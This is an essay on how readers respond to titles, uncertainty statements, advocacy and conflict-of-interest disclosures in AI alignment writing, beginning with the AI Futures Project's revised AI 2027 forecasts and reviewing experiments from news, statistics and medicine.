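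Readers also disagreed about the title. The reader who found it disingenuous to use the mode wanted a later year, both to keep the scenario relevant for longer and because the public might dismiss the authors as "tech-bro idiots" if 2027 passed uneventfully. The commenter whose point Lifland took up replied that one could just as well call it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

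The team could have kept the title and still served both purposes by writing beneath it, "We think 2027 is the single most likely year, but that it will probably take longer." All the authors could have endorsed that sentence in April 2025. It would have reached most people who opened the website, though not those who only heard the name. Lifland worried that stronger signals of doubt would damage the team's credibility with readers who aren't used to caveats. That is possible, but those readers were also the most likely to take the title literally.

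### How the authors present their forecasts now

Soon after the newspapers reported a delay, the forecasts moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

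The project now compares three forecasting methods, based on the old trend in task length, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up software engineers. The authors prefer the third. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles engineers' speed, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This points to around the middle of 2028, and the other two methods give similar dates.

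Each author then shows how far his final forecast departs from the model's and why. Kokotajlo's is one month earlier. Lifland's is later, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for this update, thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too high, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. This is much clearer than the single row of all-things-considered medians in 2025, which had almost no explanation on the page.

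It still doesn't give readers independent impressions. Kokotajlo set the doubling time at five months, although Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a shorter one, because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher. His deference therefore enters the model before he makes any final adjustment. He discloses this only in the notes on the inputs, so readers need to read those notes to avoid counting Lifland's opinion twice.

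The authors have also clarified what their forecasts assume. The 2025 supplement began by assuming no government or self-imposed slowdown, but FutureSearch's final figure in the same document allowed for government intervention. The project has since admitted that it hadn't thought much about this, and that some of its forecasters were assuming the opposite of what its supplementary materials implied. Its forecasts will now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

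Even the "all-things-considered" figures are therefore conditional. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% chance that the milestone arrives by January 2030, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will hold development back past that date. The reader's own forecast should be 0.7 × 60% = 42%, which is less than even odds. The project states the condition in its summary, next to the forecasts, where readers have a fair chance of seeing it.

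The new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title. Before its release, Lifland described the team's next scenario as at least partly a recommendation, in which the US government acts as the team hopes it will. A reader who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that the team has moved its forecast 13 years later.

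## What experiments show about labels, stated uncertainty and open advocacy

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how readers interpret the labels in alignment writing, such as titles like *AI 2027*, epistemic status notes, separately reported impressions and stated aims. The closest evidence comes from research on news articles, official statistics, climate reports and public health.

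Researchers in these fields measure different things. Suppose Ruth adds a note to her post saying that 40% is her own impression and 20% is what she believes. A researcher could ask whether readers noticed the note, whether it changed how much they trusted Ruth, or whether they could say afterwards what she believes. Only correct answers to the last question would show that the note had helped, because readers can notice a note and misunderstand it, and lower trust benefits readers if the post is weak. Researchers can easily check those answers against what Ruth says she thinks, though nobody can yet check readers' beliefs about an AI catastrophe against the outcome.

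### Experiments on AI risk

Researchers have varied the tone, source and arguments of writing on AI risk, but not its labels. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a survey experiment in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles with different emotional appeals or were in a control group. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their views barely moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. But only 87 people continued past the reading (about 22 per text), so the survey could have detected only large differences.

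The polls behind AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* are the closest thing to a test of caveats, though they were informal. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or largely disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. The pollsters later removed the counterarguments, and in the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

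If the counterarguments caused this difference, Petra had a good tactical reason to leave hers out. But the pollsters compared separate rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random, and the answers were very noisy. One of the eleven arguments said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. The poll also can't show whether the people who lowered their estimates made them more accurate.

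The argument that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", did worst at raising estimates. The average participant started at 24%, and one commenter suggested that participants had moved towards the lower figure. If so, an author who wants to alarm her readers can reassure them instead by stating a number lower than many of them had assumed.

### Labels that readers miss

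*The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments on labels such as "news" and "opinion". Readers paid little attention to the labels, which didn't change how credible they found the stories. But in the second experiment, a label that explained the type of story was easier to remember and made readers more accurate when they recommended what the label should be.

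Manafy (2019), in *Story labels alone won't restore trust*, gives percentages from a Center for Media Engagement study that looks like part of the same research. It compared the usual label above a story with an "explainer" inside the story, which defined the label. Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether the article had a label and which one:

| Version of the article | Answered correctly | Could not recall |
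|---|---|---|
| No label | 25% | 63% |
| Label above the story | 24% | 58% |
| Explainer inside the story | 66% | 24% |

When asked what the label had been, most people said "news". Readers of unlabelled claims in an alignment essay may similarly assume that any probability is the author's considered forecast.

The explainer is the most encouraging result for the norm of telling readers what kind of claim they are reading. Recalling a label only tests attention, but Peacock and colleagues also found that readers became better at judging what type of story they had read, which is a form of accuracy. An epistemic status note is more like the label that failed, since it usually sits above the text and often assumes that readers know the term. Ruth would probably do better to explain her 40% and her 20% in the paragraph where they appear.

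In *The effects of transparency cues on news source credibility online*, Andrew Otis (2022) found that people rated a news outlet as more credible when search results labelled its opinion pieces. Otis showed 389 people an imitation Google results page with four sets of three story previews, and randomised whether opinion pieces carried a label, whether the headlines leaned left or right, and whether the stories came from CNN, Fox News or no named outlet. Otis concluded that the labels increased credibility by helping participants tell news from opinion, and the pattern held for both liberals and conservatives.

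His dissertation, *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, includes another experiment, in which 275 people saw a feed that mixed stories from several outlets. More prominent labels had no effect there. Otis suspects that people who search for something specific think harder about where it comes from than people who scroll through a feed. The abstract reports a p-value below 0.01 for the search experiment, so chance is unlikely to explain that result, but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

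These findings are compatible with those of Peacock and colleagues, because Otis asked about the outlet and they asked about the story. A reader who sees the word "opinion" can think just as little of a slanted column but stop blaming the newspaper for it. Readers might likewise blame Coefficient Giving or the EA Forum less for an essay if its author marked it as a personal view. That would benefit these organisations, but trusting an outlet more helps readers only if the outlet deserves it.

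Two other lines of research measured what people believed, with less encouraging results. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022) reports a field experiment that added ratings of news sources to people's social media feeds and search results. After three weeks, the researchers couldn't detect any change in how much low-quality news people read. Among 3,337 survey respondents, they also ruled out even small average effects on how accurate people considered some popular false claims.

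The other experiment comes up in a comment on the forum post *Potential downsides of EA's epistemic norms (which overall seem great to me)*. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang studied people who keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. A general warning that the media don't always check facts before publishing helped a little, and a detailed warning about the mistake people tend to make helped more. Combining the detailed warning with another explanation of the events worked best, but some people still used the retracted information.

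The commenter concluded from this that writers should put an epistemic status at the top of a post, but shouldn't assume that it makes careless claims safe. Retractions are only an analogy for caveats, because a retraction is a stronger signal. But the analogy suggests that "rough thoughts" is too general to help much, and that Ruth should give readers something to remember instead of the 40%, such as her 20%.

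### Ranges and admissions of doubt

Lifland worried that stronger signals of doubt would cost *AI 2027* credibility with readers who aren't used to them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear on official statistics. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were the average ratings out of seven:

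| Text | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or trust in the source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a point and trust in the source by about a third of a point. Across the four online experiments (4,249 participants in total), a range had a small standardised effect on trust in the number, −0.15, compared with −0.55 for a verbal statement. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

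The subject made little difference. In an experiment on immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. The researchers also tested a real BBC News article about unemployment in October 2019. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered the survey, those who saw the range found the number slightly more uncertain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other readers did.

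Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with covid statistics in 12 countries. With 10,519 participants, they could detect a small loss of trust in the number when it came with a range, about 0.15 points out of seven, but they found no significant loss of trust in the source. The verbal statement reduced both kinds of trust more. In a further study, 2,309 British people read about either the previous week's covid deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast is closer to alignment writing, which is mostly about the future. Giving a range left trust intact for both the past deaths and the forecast.

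These results answer part of Lifland's worry, but they don't show that readers learned anything from the ranges. In the British covid study, participants who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081 rated it no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone. Van der Bles and colleagues had also found that doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Some readers may keep trusting a number with a range because they pay little attention to the range, in which case it protects the author's reputation without telling them how far to rely on her.

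A single hedging word had even less effect. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as people who read "116,000" did.

Klein had the opposite worry to Lifland's, that readers would trust an author too much if she admitted her doubts. Kerr and colleagues never found that uncertainty raised trust, although they cite other research, on earthquakes and the climate, in which it did. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in some earlier American studies, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

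A bigger difficulty is that all these experiments studied what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the number itself. Epistemic status notes mostly describe indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind a claim. An author can't easily turn "I skimmed a dozen papers" into a range.

Claudia Schneider and colleagues tested this kind of caveat in 2021 with 2,140 Americans, who saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents covid. Those told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective than those told nothing about its quality. Telling people the evidence was strong made no significant difference. People apparently assumed the evidence was good unless told otherwise.

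This is some of the best support for epistemic status notes, because the readers who got the warning adjusted in the right direction. It also shows why authors might avoid them. If Ruth admits she only skimmed the papers on inspection methods, she will probably lose some trust, while a rival who skimmed the same papers and says nothing will keep it.

### What readers think "likely" means

In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues measured more directly how accurately readers interpret stated uncertainty. They gave 223 people sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked what probability each one conveyed. In its reports, the IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. The participants' answers varied widely and often fell outside these ranges, even when they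 could consult the definitions. The answers also depended partly on what the participants already believed about climate change.

The team later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their estimates came closer to the official meaning when the researchers put the numerical range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The pattern was much the same in every country.

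Small shifts towards 50% matter most when a probability is near 0% or 100%. If an author writes that a safety method will "very likely" work, meaning 95%, and a reader takes this as 75%, the reader thinks failure is five times as likely as the author does. Similarly, an author who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" to calm people could leave them more worried than she is.

This is good evidence for Muehlhauser's advice to use numbers where it matters, because the researchers compared what readers understood with what the writers had meant. It supports Gwern's fixed phrases less strongly, unless the number appears next to the phrase every time. A table of definitions elsewhere on the website would probably not be enough, since Budescu's participants misread the phrases even with the definitions available.

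### Scientists who recommend policies

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate openly. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. In one version, he only reported a finding about carbon dioxide. In others, he described the risks, discussed the pros and cons of policies, called for action in general terms, or recommended a specific policy.

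Participants found the climate scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions. His credibility was lower only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, not when he recommended limiting carbon dioxide from existing coal-fired ones. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't change significantly in any version. We can't tell from the experiment why nuclear power was different. Participants may have disliked the policy, or not expected a climate scientist to recommend it.

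Jon Agley and colleagues later compared what they call cognitive claims, such as research results, with normative claims about what people should do in response. In their randomised trial, Americans saw a social media post about face masks with or without normative language. The normative version had no clear effect on trust in science or scientists overall, though there were signs that the effect depended on people's politics.

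In 2020 the journal *Nature* openly endorsed Joe Biden for president. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants about the endorsement. Among Donald Trump's supporters, this sharply reduced trust in *Nature*. It also made them less likely to take up an offer of *Nature*'s articles on how well covid vaccines worked, and it lowered their trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters hardly reacted. Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

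Zhang recorded what people chose to read as well as how they felt, so his result is better evidence of harm to readers than a trust rating is. The people who reacted badly ended up with less information. Kotcher's experiment is the closer match for alignment writers who recommend a licensing law, because they are not endorsing a party. It may no longer be the closer match if one American party takes up AI regulation and the other opposes it.

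None of these authors disclosed a hidden aim, since anyone could see what the scientist or the journal wanted. *Values in environmental research* (2017), by Kevin Elliott and colleagues, came closer to testing such a disclosure. A fictional scientist assessed the health risks of a chemical used in plastics, and in some versions he acknowledged his values. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that this could lower his credibility, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether his conclusion went against them.

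By this account, Petra would lose some readers if she wrote that she wanted a licensing law, mainly those who oppose one. An advocate would see that as a drawback, but some loss of trust is reasonable for readers, because her essay leaves out arguments against the law. Readers need to discount the essay by about the right amount. None of these studies tested whether people do this, or whether participants could separate what the scientist had found from what he wanted done.

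Advocates can also use experiments to decide what to stress. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and those about existential risk had the least. An organisation whose staff mainly fear extinction could use this result to justify talking about jobs, much as Ruth talked to the minister about cyberattacks. The tests didn't measure whether people would come away knowing what the organisation believes.

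There is also some evidence that writing about extinction does not distract readers from AI's immediate harms, although fear of this is a common reason for avoiding the subject. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. So an author who fears both can say so without drawing concern away from immediate harms, though the experiments tested only the effect of briefly reading headlines.

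### Forum readers and journalists

Most of these participants were members of the public reading something short by a person or organisation they had no relationship with. Regular forum readers know what an epistemic status is and where to find it, so they should notice one more often than newspaper readers notice "analysis". Many are also used to forecasts and may pay more attention to the width of a range than Kerr's participants did, as the forum critics who compared the medians in *AI 2027* did.

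The results on probability words probably carry over better. Budescu's participants made their mistakes even with definitions in front of them, and forum readers have no agreed definitions of "plausible" or "likely". The trust results carry over least well. Readers who have followed Yudkowsky for ten years won't change their opinion of him because he gives one range, and they may skip a familiar kind of note because they think they already know what is in it.

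Newcomers to a forum are closer to the people in the experiments. The EA Forum's *Epistemic status* says that the phrase can confuse newcomers and suggests linking it to a definition. That is better than nothing, but readers have to click the link, whereas the explainer labels in the experiments worked with the definition already in view. Writing "How sure I am" instead of "Epistemic status" would avoid the need for a link.

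Journalists don't know the conventions either, but they read for a different purpose and can call the author. Their mistakes also reach far more people, as the coverage of *AI 2027* showed. None of these experiments tested journalists, so it's safest to assume that they will miss what the public misses, particularly a label outside the passage they want to quote. The BBC experiment is relevant because it tested a sentence that a newspaper could print. If Ruth tells a reporter "about 20%, though I could defend anything from 5% to 50%", the reporter can quote the range without much risk of putting readers off. Saying only that the whole subject is very uncertain would probably lose her more trust and tell readers less.

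A direct test on alignment essays would not be expensive. Researchers could write three versions of Ruth's post: one with no labels, one with an epistemic status at the top, and one that explains each number where it appears. They would ask readers what Ruth believes, what her 60% assumes and what she wants governments to do, then score the answers for accuracy. If the explanation helped as much as it did in the news study, where correct answers rose from 24% to 66%, about 20 readers per version would usually be enough to detect the effect. They would need nearly 400 per version to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. They should recruit forum regulars and journalists separately, and ask the journalists to write a headline as well.

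## What experiments show about disclosed conflicts of interest

Suppose a group that campaigns for AI regulation pays Ruth's salary, and she says so at the top of her post. Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that readers will estimate how much the job could have biased her argument and discount her conclusion accordingly. In experiments, readers have often failed to do this. Some discount too little, some reject good advice along with bad, and some trust an author more once they know about her stake. The experiments come from economics, medicine and consumer blogs, and none seems to have used an alignment essay.

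### How large the discount should be

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, show how a perfectly rational reader would calculate how much to discount research with a conflict of interest. One of their examples is research on whether central banks can raise economic output by buying bonds. In an earlier review, every paper by central bank staff found a significant effect on output, but only half of the papers by outsiders did.

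Imagine a reader who thinks it equally likely that the policy works or doesn't. If a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an outsider's positive result should move him to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%.

Now suppose that bias turns half of the central bankers' would-be negative results into positive ones. They will report an effect 90% of the time if it is real and 52.5% of the time if it isn't, so their positive result should move him only to

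0.9 / (0.9 + 0.525) ≈ 63%.

If a reader doesn't know who wrote the study but thinks central bankers write 60% of such papers, his trust in it should be just over 75%. Learning that a central banker wrote it should then lower his trust by about 16%.

By the same figures, an author who has no stake but doesn't disclose that deserves 94% and gets 75%, because her readers can't tell her from the central bankers. An alignment author with nothing to disclose therefore has a good reason to say so.

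How much to discount a claim for a conflict of interest also depends on how much the author relied on their own judgement. Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 medical articles on industry sponsorship. Their results imply that if half of all independent studies favoured a product, about 56% of sponsored randomised trials would, compared with 96% of sponsored observational studies. Barrios and colleagues suggest that trials are harder to bias because researchers have to register their methods in advance. Someone writing an alignment essay has more freedom than researchers in either kind of study, because they choose the arguments, comparisons and assumptions. But nobody has measured how much a conflict of interest biases such essays, so even careful readers have to guess how much to discount them.

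### Readers who are asked about a conflict

Barrios and colleagues also surveyed 1,500 Americans and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from the profession's leaders. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, seven in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

Trust in the economics findings fell by about 30% on average. It fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among the leading ones. The type of stake mattered more than the type of reader:

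| Stake | Example from the survey | Average fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Career | The author found that companies underpay their chief executives, and wanted a seat on a company's board. | 36% |
| Money | The author studied a trading strategy and took fees from a firm that uses it. | 27% |
| Data access | A company supplied private data, and in the worst case could review the paper before publication. | 20% to 52% |
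| Ideology | The author studied access to abortion and had given large sums to a political party. | 17% |
| Reputation | The author had already written a book on the same side of the question. | 12% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. People answered in words, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. When they used a language model to convert the same phrases to numbers, it gave 50% and 75%, which would have made the average fall in trust much larger.

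When alignment authors disclose a conflict of interest, it is usually financial. The survey suggests that readers would care at least as much if a researcher hoped to work for the company she was writing about, or had tested its unreleased model on condition that the company could read her paper first.

The size of a stake mattered less to respondents. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits the view that bias is motivated reasoning, which a small payment can set off, better than the view that researchers sell their results. Respondents may also have reacted to the word "fee" without thinking much about the amount. In that case they will be too hard on authors with small stakes or too easy on those with large ones.

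They did notice, at least sometimes, whether a finding suited its author. Their trust fell by 32% when a Republican donor found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but did not change significantly when a Republican donor found that it raised them. The public's trust, however, fell by 19% when an author had written a book in favour of higher taxes, even when his new paper contradicted the book. Chicago Booth's summary of the survey, *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*, reports that such conflicts "didn't register with ordinary Americans at all". The fall in trust shows that the conflict did register, but the direction of the finding made no difference. It is a mistake to trust an author less for changing his mind in public.

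Specialists lost less trust in papers from their own field. When the trading paper's author had taken $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists lowered their trust by 15% and economists who study industries and competition lowered theirs by 36%. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, financial economists lowered their trust by 39% and the competition economists by 23%. Specialists' initial trust in papers from their own field was no lower than anyone else's, which suggests they had not already allowed for conflicts. Barrios and colleagues conclude that specialists underestimate how much conflicts bias their colleagues. Alternatively, specialists may know their colleagues' work well enough to see that it is sound. Alignment researchers judging a friend's ties to an AI company would find it hard to tell which explanation applied to them.

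Barrios and colleagues checked whether people discounted by the right amount by comparing the 16% from the central bank example with the nearest case in their survey, an economist who had been an expert witness for the US government. They report a fall of 14.5% for that case, but this seems to be the average of two versions of the question, one that didn't mention his pay (8%) and one that put it at $400,000 (21%). If so, the average reader was close to the ideal only when an answer that was too low was averaged with one that was too high.

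### Readers who meet a disclosure in passing

Outside surveys, people usually come across a disclosure while doing something else, and they often react to it less. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial at a medical journal with 885 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Only some reviewers received the authors' full disclosure forms before they started. The forms made no detectable difference to how the reviewers, whose job was to find weaknesses, rated the manuscripts.

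Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) found a modest effect in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*. By Barrios and colleagues' account, disclosed ties to industry made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of important research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues think the true effect was larger, because the people who choose the articles may not want to offend powerful authors.

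In some experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest made an author more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments on blog posts. In several of the experiments, people aged 18 to 24 read "10 ways to make a small space seem BIG", a post by a young blogger called Carly that praised a website for finding flats. Some also saw a statement in large bold type that the website had paid her for the review. Those readers trusted Carly more, particularly her expertise, and were more likely to say they would take her advice and click on the link. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards.

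Readers may have taken the payment as a sign that Carly was important enough for a company to hire. When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, its effect weakened and readers began to see her as biased. Even then, the post was often at least as persuasive as without a disclosure.

The field study covered more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 posts disclosed a conflict of interest, and they drew more positive comments than the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments provide, because companies may sponsor the bloggers whose readers already like them best.

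Disclosing a bias can also make patients more likely to choose the treatment their doctor favours. In *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sunita Sah describes recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had prostate cancer. Some surgeons added that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. The two groups of surgeons may have differed in other ways, so Sah's team ran an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Among the men who heard the surgeon admit the bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who heard the admission also trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

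The results of the survey and the blog experiments conflict less than they seem to. Barrios and colleagues showed people a conflict of interest on its own, told them the study was about conflicts, and asked how it affected their trust, so they could hardly avoid thinking about it. Carly's disclosure appeared among decorating tips, and most of the readers who saw it forgot it. The blog readers who had to write about the disclosure were most like the survey's respondents, and they did become suspicious. Attention can't explain the whole difference, though, because those readers still didn't turn against the post. Perhaps people expect bloggers to take money and scholars not to, or care less about being misled about furniture.

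Someone reading a long alignment essay, much like Carly's readers, has plenty of other things to think about. The disclosure may also sound like a qualification. From "I used to work at OpenAI", a reader learns about old loyalties and perhaps shares, but also that the author has seen the technology up close. A reader who learns that an author runs an AI investment fund, as Aschenbrenner did, may conclude mainly that the author must know a lot about AI. That may be true, but the reader should still discount the author's claims about how much money AI will make.

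Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most alignment authors with a stake probably believe what they write, so disclosure may help their readers less than the more hopeful results suggest.

### Advice that people distrust and still follow

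A reader can also correctly discount a claim and still act on it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, tested this in six experiments. In one, people chose between two dice with different prizes after hearing from an adviser. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B on average, and in pilot studies over 95% of people preferred it. But the adviser earned a reward only if the other person picked B, and most advisers recommended it. When advisers didn't disclose the reward, 52% of people picked B, compared with 81% when they did.

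The people who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but followed it because they felt awkward about depriving the adviser of his reward. Sah also describes an experiment on a ferry, in which a man offered passengers $5 for filling in a survey and then suggested they take a lottery ticket instead. The ticket was worth slightly less on average. When he only recommended it, 20% of passengers took it. This rose to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they did. Some passengers said they hadn't wanted to imply that he was biased.

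Two changes removed most of the pressure to follow the adviser. When a third party disclosed the adviser's reward, 52% of people picked the worse die, compared with 84% when the adviser disclosed it himself, though they trusted his advice about equally in both cases. When people could change their minds after the adviser had left, the share who followed his advice fell from 88% to 50%.

This pressure is probably weak for an essay. Ruth will never find out whether a stranger accepted her 40%, and she loses nothing if he closes the page. The same researchers found less pressure when people only had to imagine a conversation. In scenarios where a doctor disclosed a stake in the treatment he recommended, people said they would be no more likely to follow his advice than if he had said nothing, and in some cases less likely. The pressure could return in the comments, where a reader would have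 to question Ruth's motives in front of her and her friends. It could also affect a colleague who checks her draft and knows that her next grant depends on it.

### What disclosure does to the author

The usual objection to disclosure is that readers ignore it, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can also make the advice worse. In the experiment, advisers who had looked closely at jars of coins helped other people guess what the coins were worth, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Of these, the advisers who had to disclose the incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't. They felt they had given fair warning, and they had a reason to inflate their figures in case listeners discounted them. The listeners did not discount the figures enough to correct for the exaggeration.

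Disclosing a conflict of interest can make a listener more sceptical and still leave their guess further from the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar is worth $20. An adviser who doesn't disclose a conflict says $24, and the listener subtracts $1 and guesses $23. An adviser who discloses one says $28, and the listener subtracts $3 and guesses $25.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied the two motives further. In 2019, Sah repeated Cain and colleagues' main study of advisers, using recommendations about house prices, and again found that advisers who disclosed their conflicts of interest gave more biased advice. She found little or no sign that the people they advised adjusted for it.

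In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), however, Sah found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers felt that clients should come first, and more biased where they felt that everyone was looking after themselves. On her account, disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of what their profession expects.

An author on a research forum may become more careful after disclosing a stake, because critics there will check her claims and remember her mistakes. An author who sees herself as one campaigner among others may feel that "I work for an advocacy group" entitles her to leave out the other side. She can reduce this risk by finishing the argument before she writes the disclosure and asking a critic to read the argument alone. If the critic finds a claim too strong, she shouldn't use the disclosure to justify keeping it.

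### Where a disclosure should stand, and who should make it

A disclosure on a separate page will reach few people. In one study that Sah cites, only 8% of participants could find their own doctor on a public website that lists payments from industry. A direct message reaches more. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment with 1,903 hospital patients, some of whom were sent a letter about their doctor's financial ties before their appointment. Sah reports that 57% of the patients who were sent the letter later knew about the conflict. But they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did, perhaps because finding a new doctor is hard when you are ill.

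Sah advises giving people the disclosure before the advice, in clear and prominent words, and getting them to think about it. Carly's disclosure was clear and prominent already, so the last part may matter most. An author can't make her readers write down their thoughts, but she can tell them which claim to check. Ruth might write:

> A group that campaigns for AI regulation pays my salary, and I would probably have to leave if I decided regulation was unnecessary. This is most likely to have affected my 60%, which assumes no new regulation. I suggest deciding how likely you think that is before you use the number.

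Nobody has tested a note like this. It requires less of readers than the writing task in the blog experiments, so its effect would probably be smaller. But it does not sound like a credential, and a reader who follows the instruction will have examined the assumption even if he forgets who pays the writer.

In the dice experiment, the main advantage of having a third party disclose a conflict was that it relieved a social pressure that essay readers hardly feel. A better reason to involve a third party is that authors misjudge their own disclosures. Barrios and colleagues found that 78% of economists considered their own past disclosures adequate and another 17% considered them mostly adequate. Only 2% said that economists in general disclose adequately, and 43% said they mostly do. A forum could ask every author the same questions about employers, funders and investments, and print the answers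 beside the byline. The author would still write the note about which claims to check, because the standard questions wouldn't identify them.

Any of these methods can also make readers dismiss good work. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who have a conflict of interest but give good advice, and called the result a "disclosure penalty". Authors who disclose the most are most at risk, which is a reason to apply the same rule to everyone.

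### Removing the conflict

Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people find it very hard to know what to make of a disclosure, and that we should look more at eliminating conflicts. For example, in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52% when a company supplied data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. The researchers still needed the company's data, but the company had lost its easiest way to influence the result. Barrios and colleagues want journals to reject papers whose data providers can review them for any purpose except protecting confidential information. A similar rule for alignment research would cover studies of a company's unreleased models, and could also forbid contracts that hide a funder, like the one Epoch signed with OpenAI.

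An author can remove some stakes before she writes, by selling her shares or turning down a consulting fee, but she can't easily give up a marriage, a career or a reputation for having predicted disaster. Some stakes also come with knowledge, so if forums published only authors with no connection to AI companies, readers would lose most of what insiders can tell them. Barrios and colleagues make a similar point about economics, and say their results don't justify banning ties with industry.

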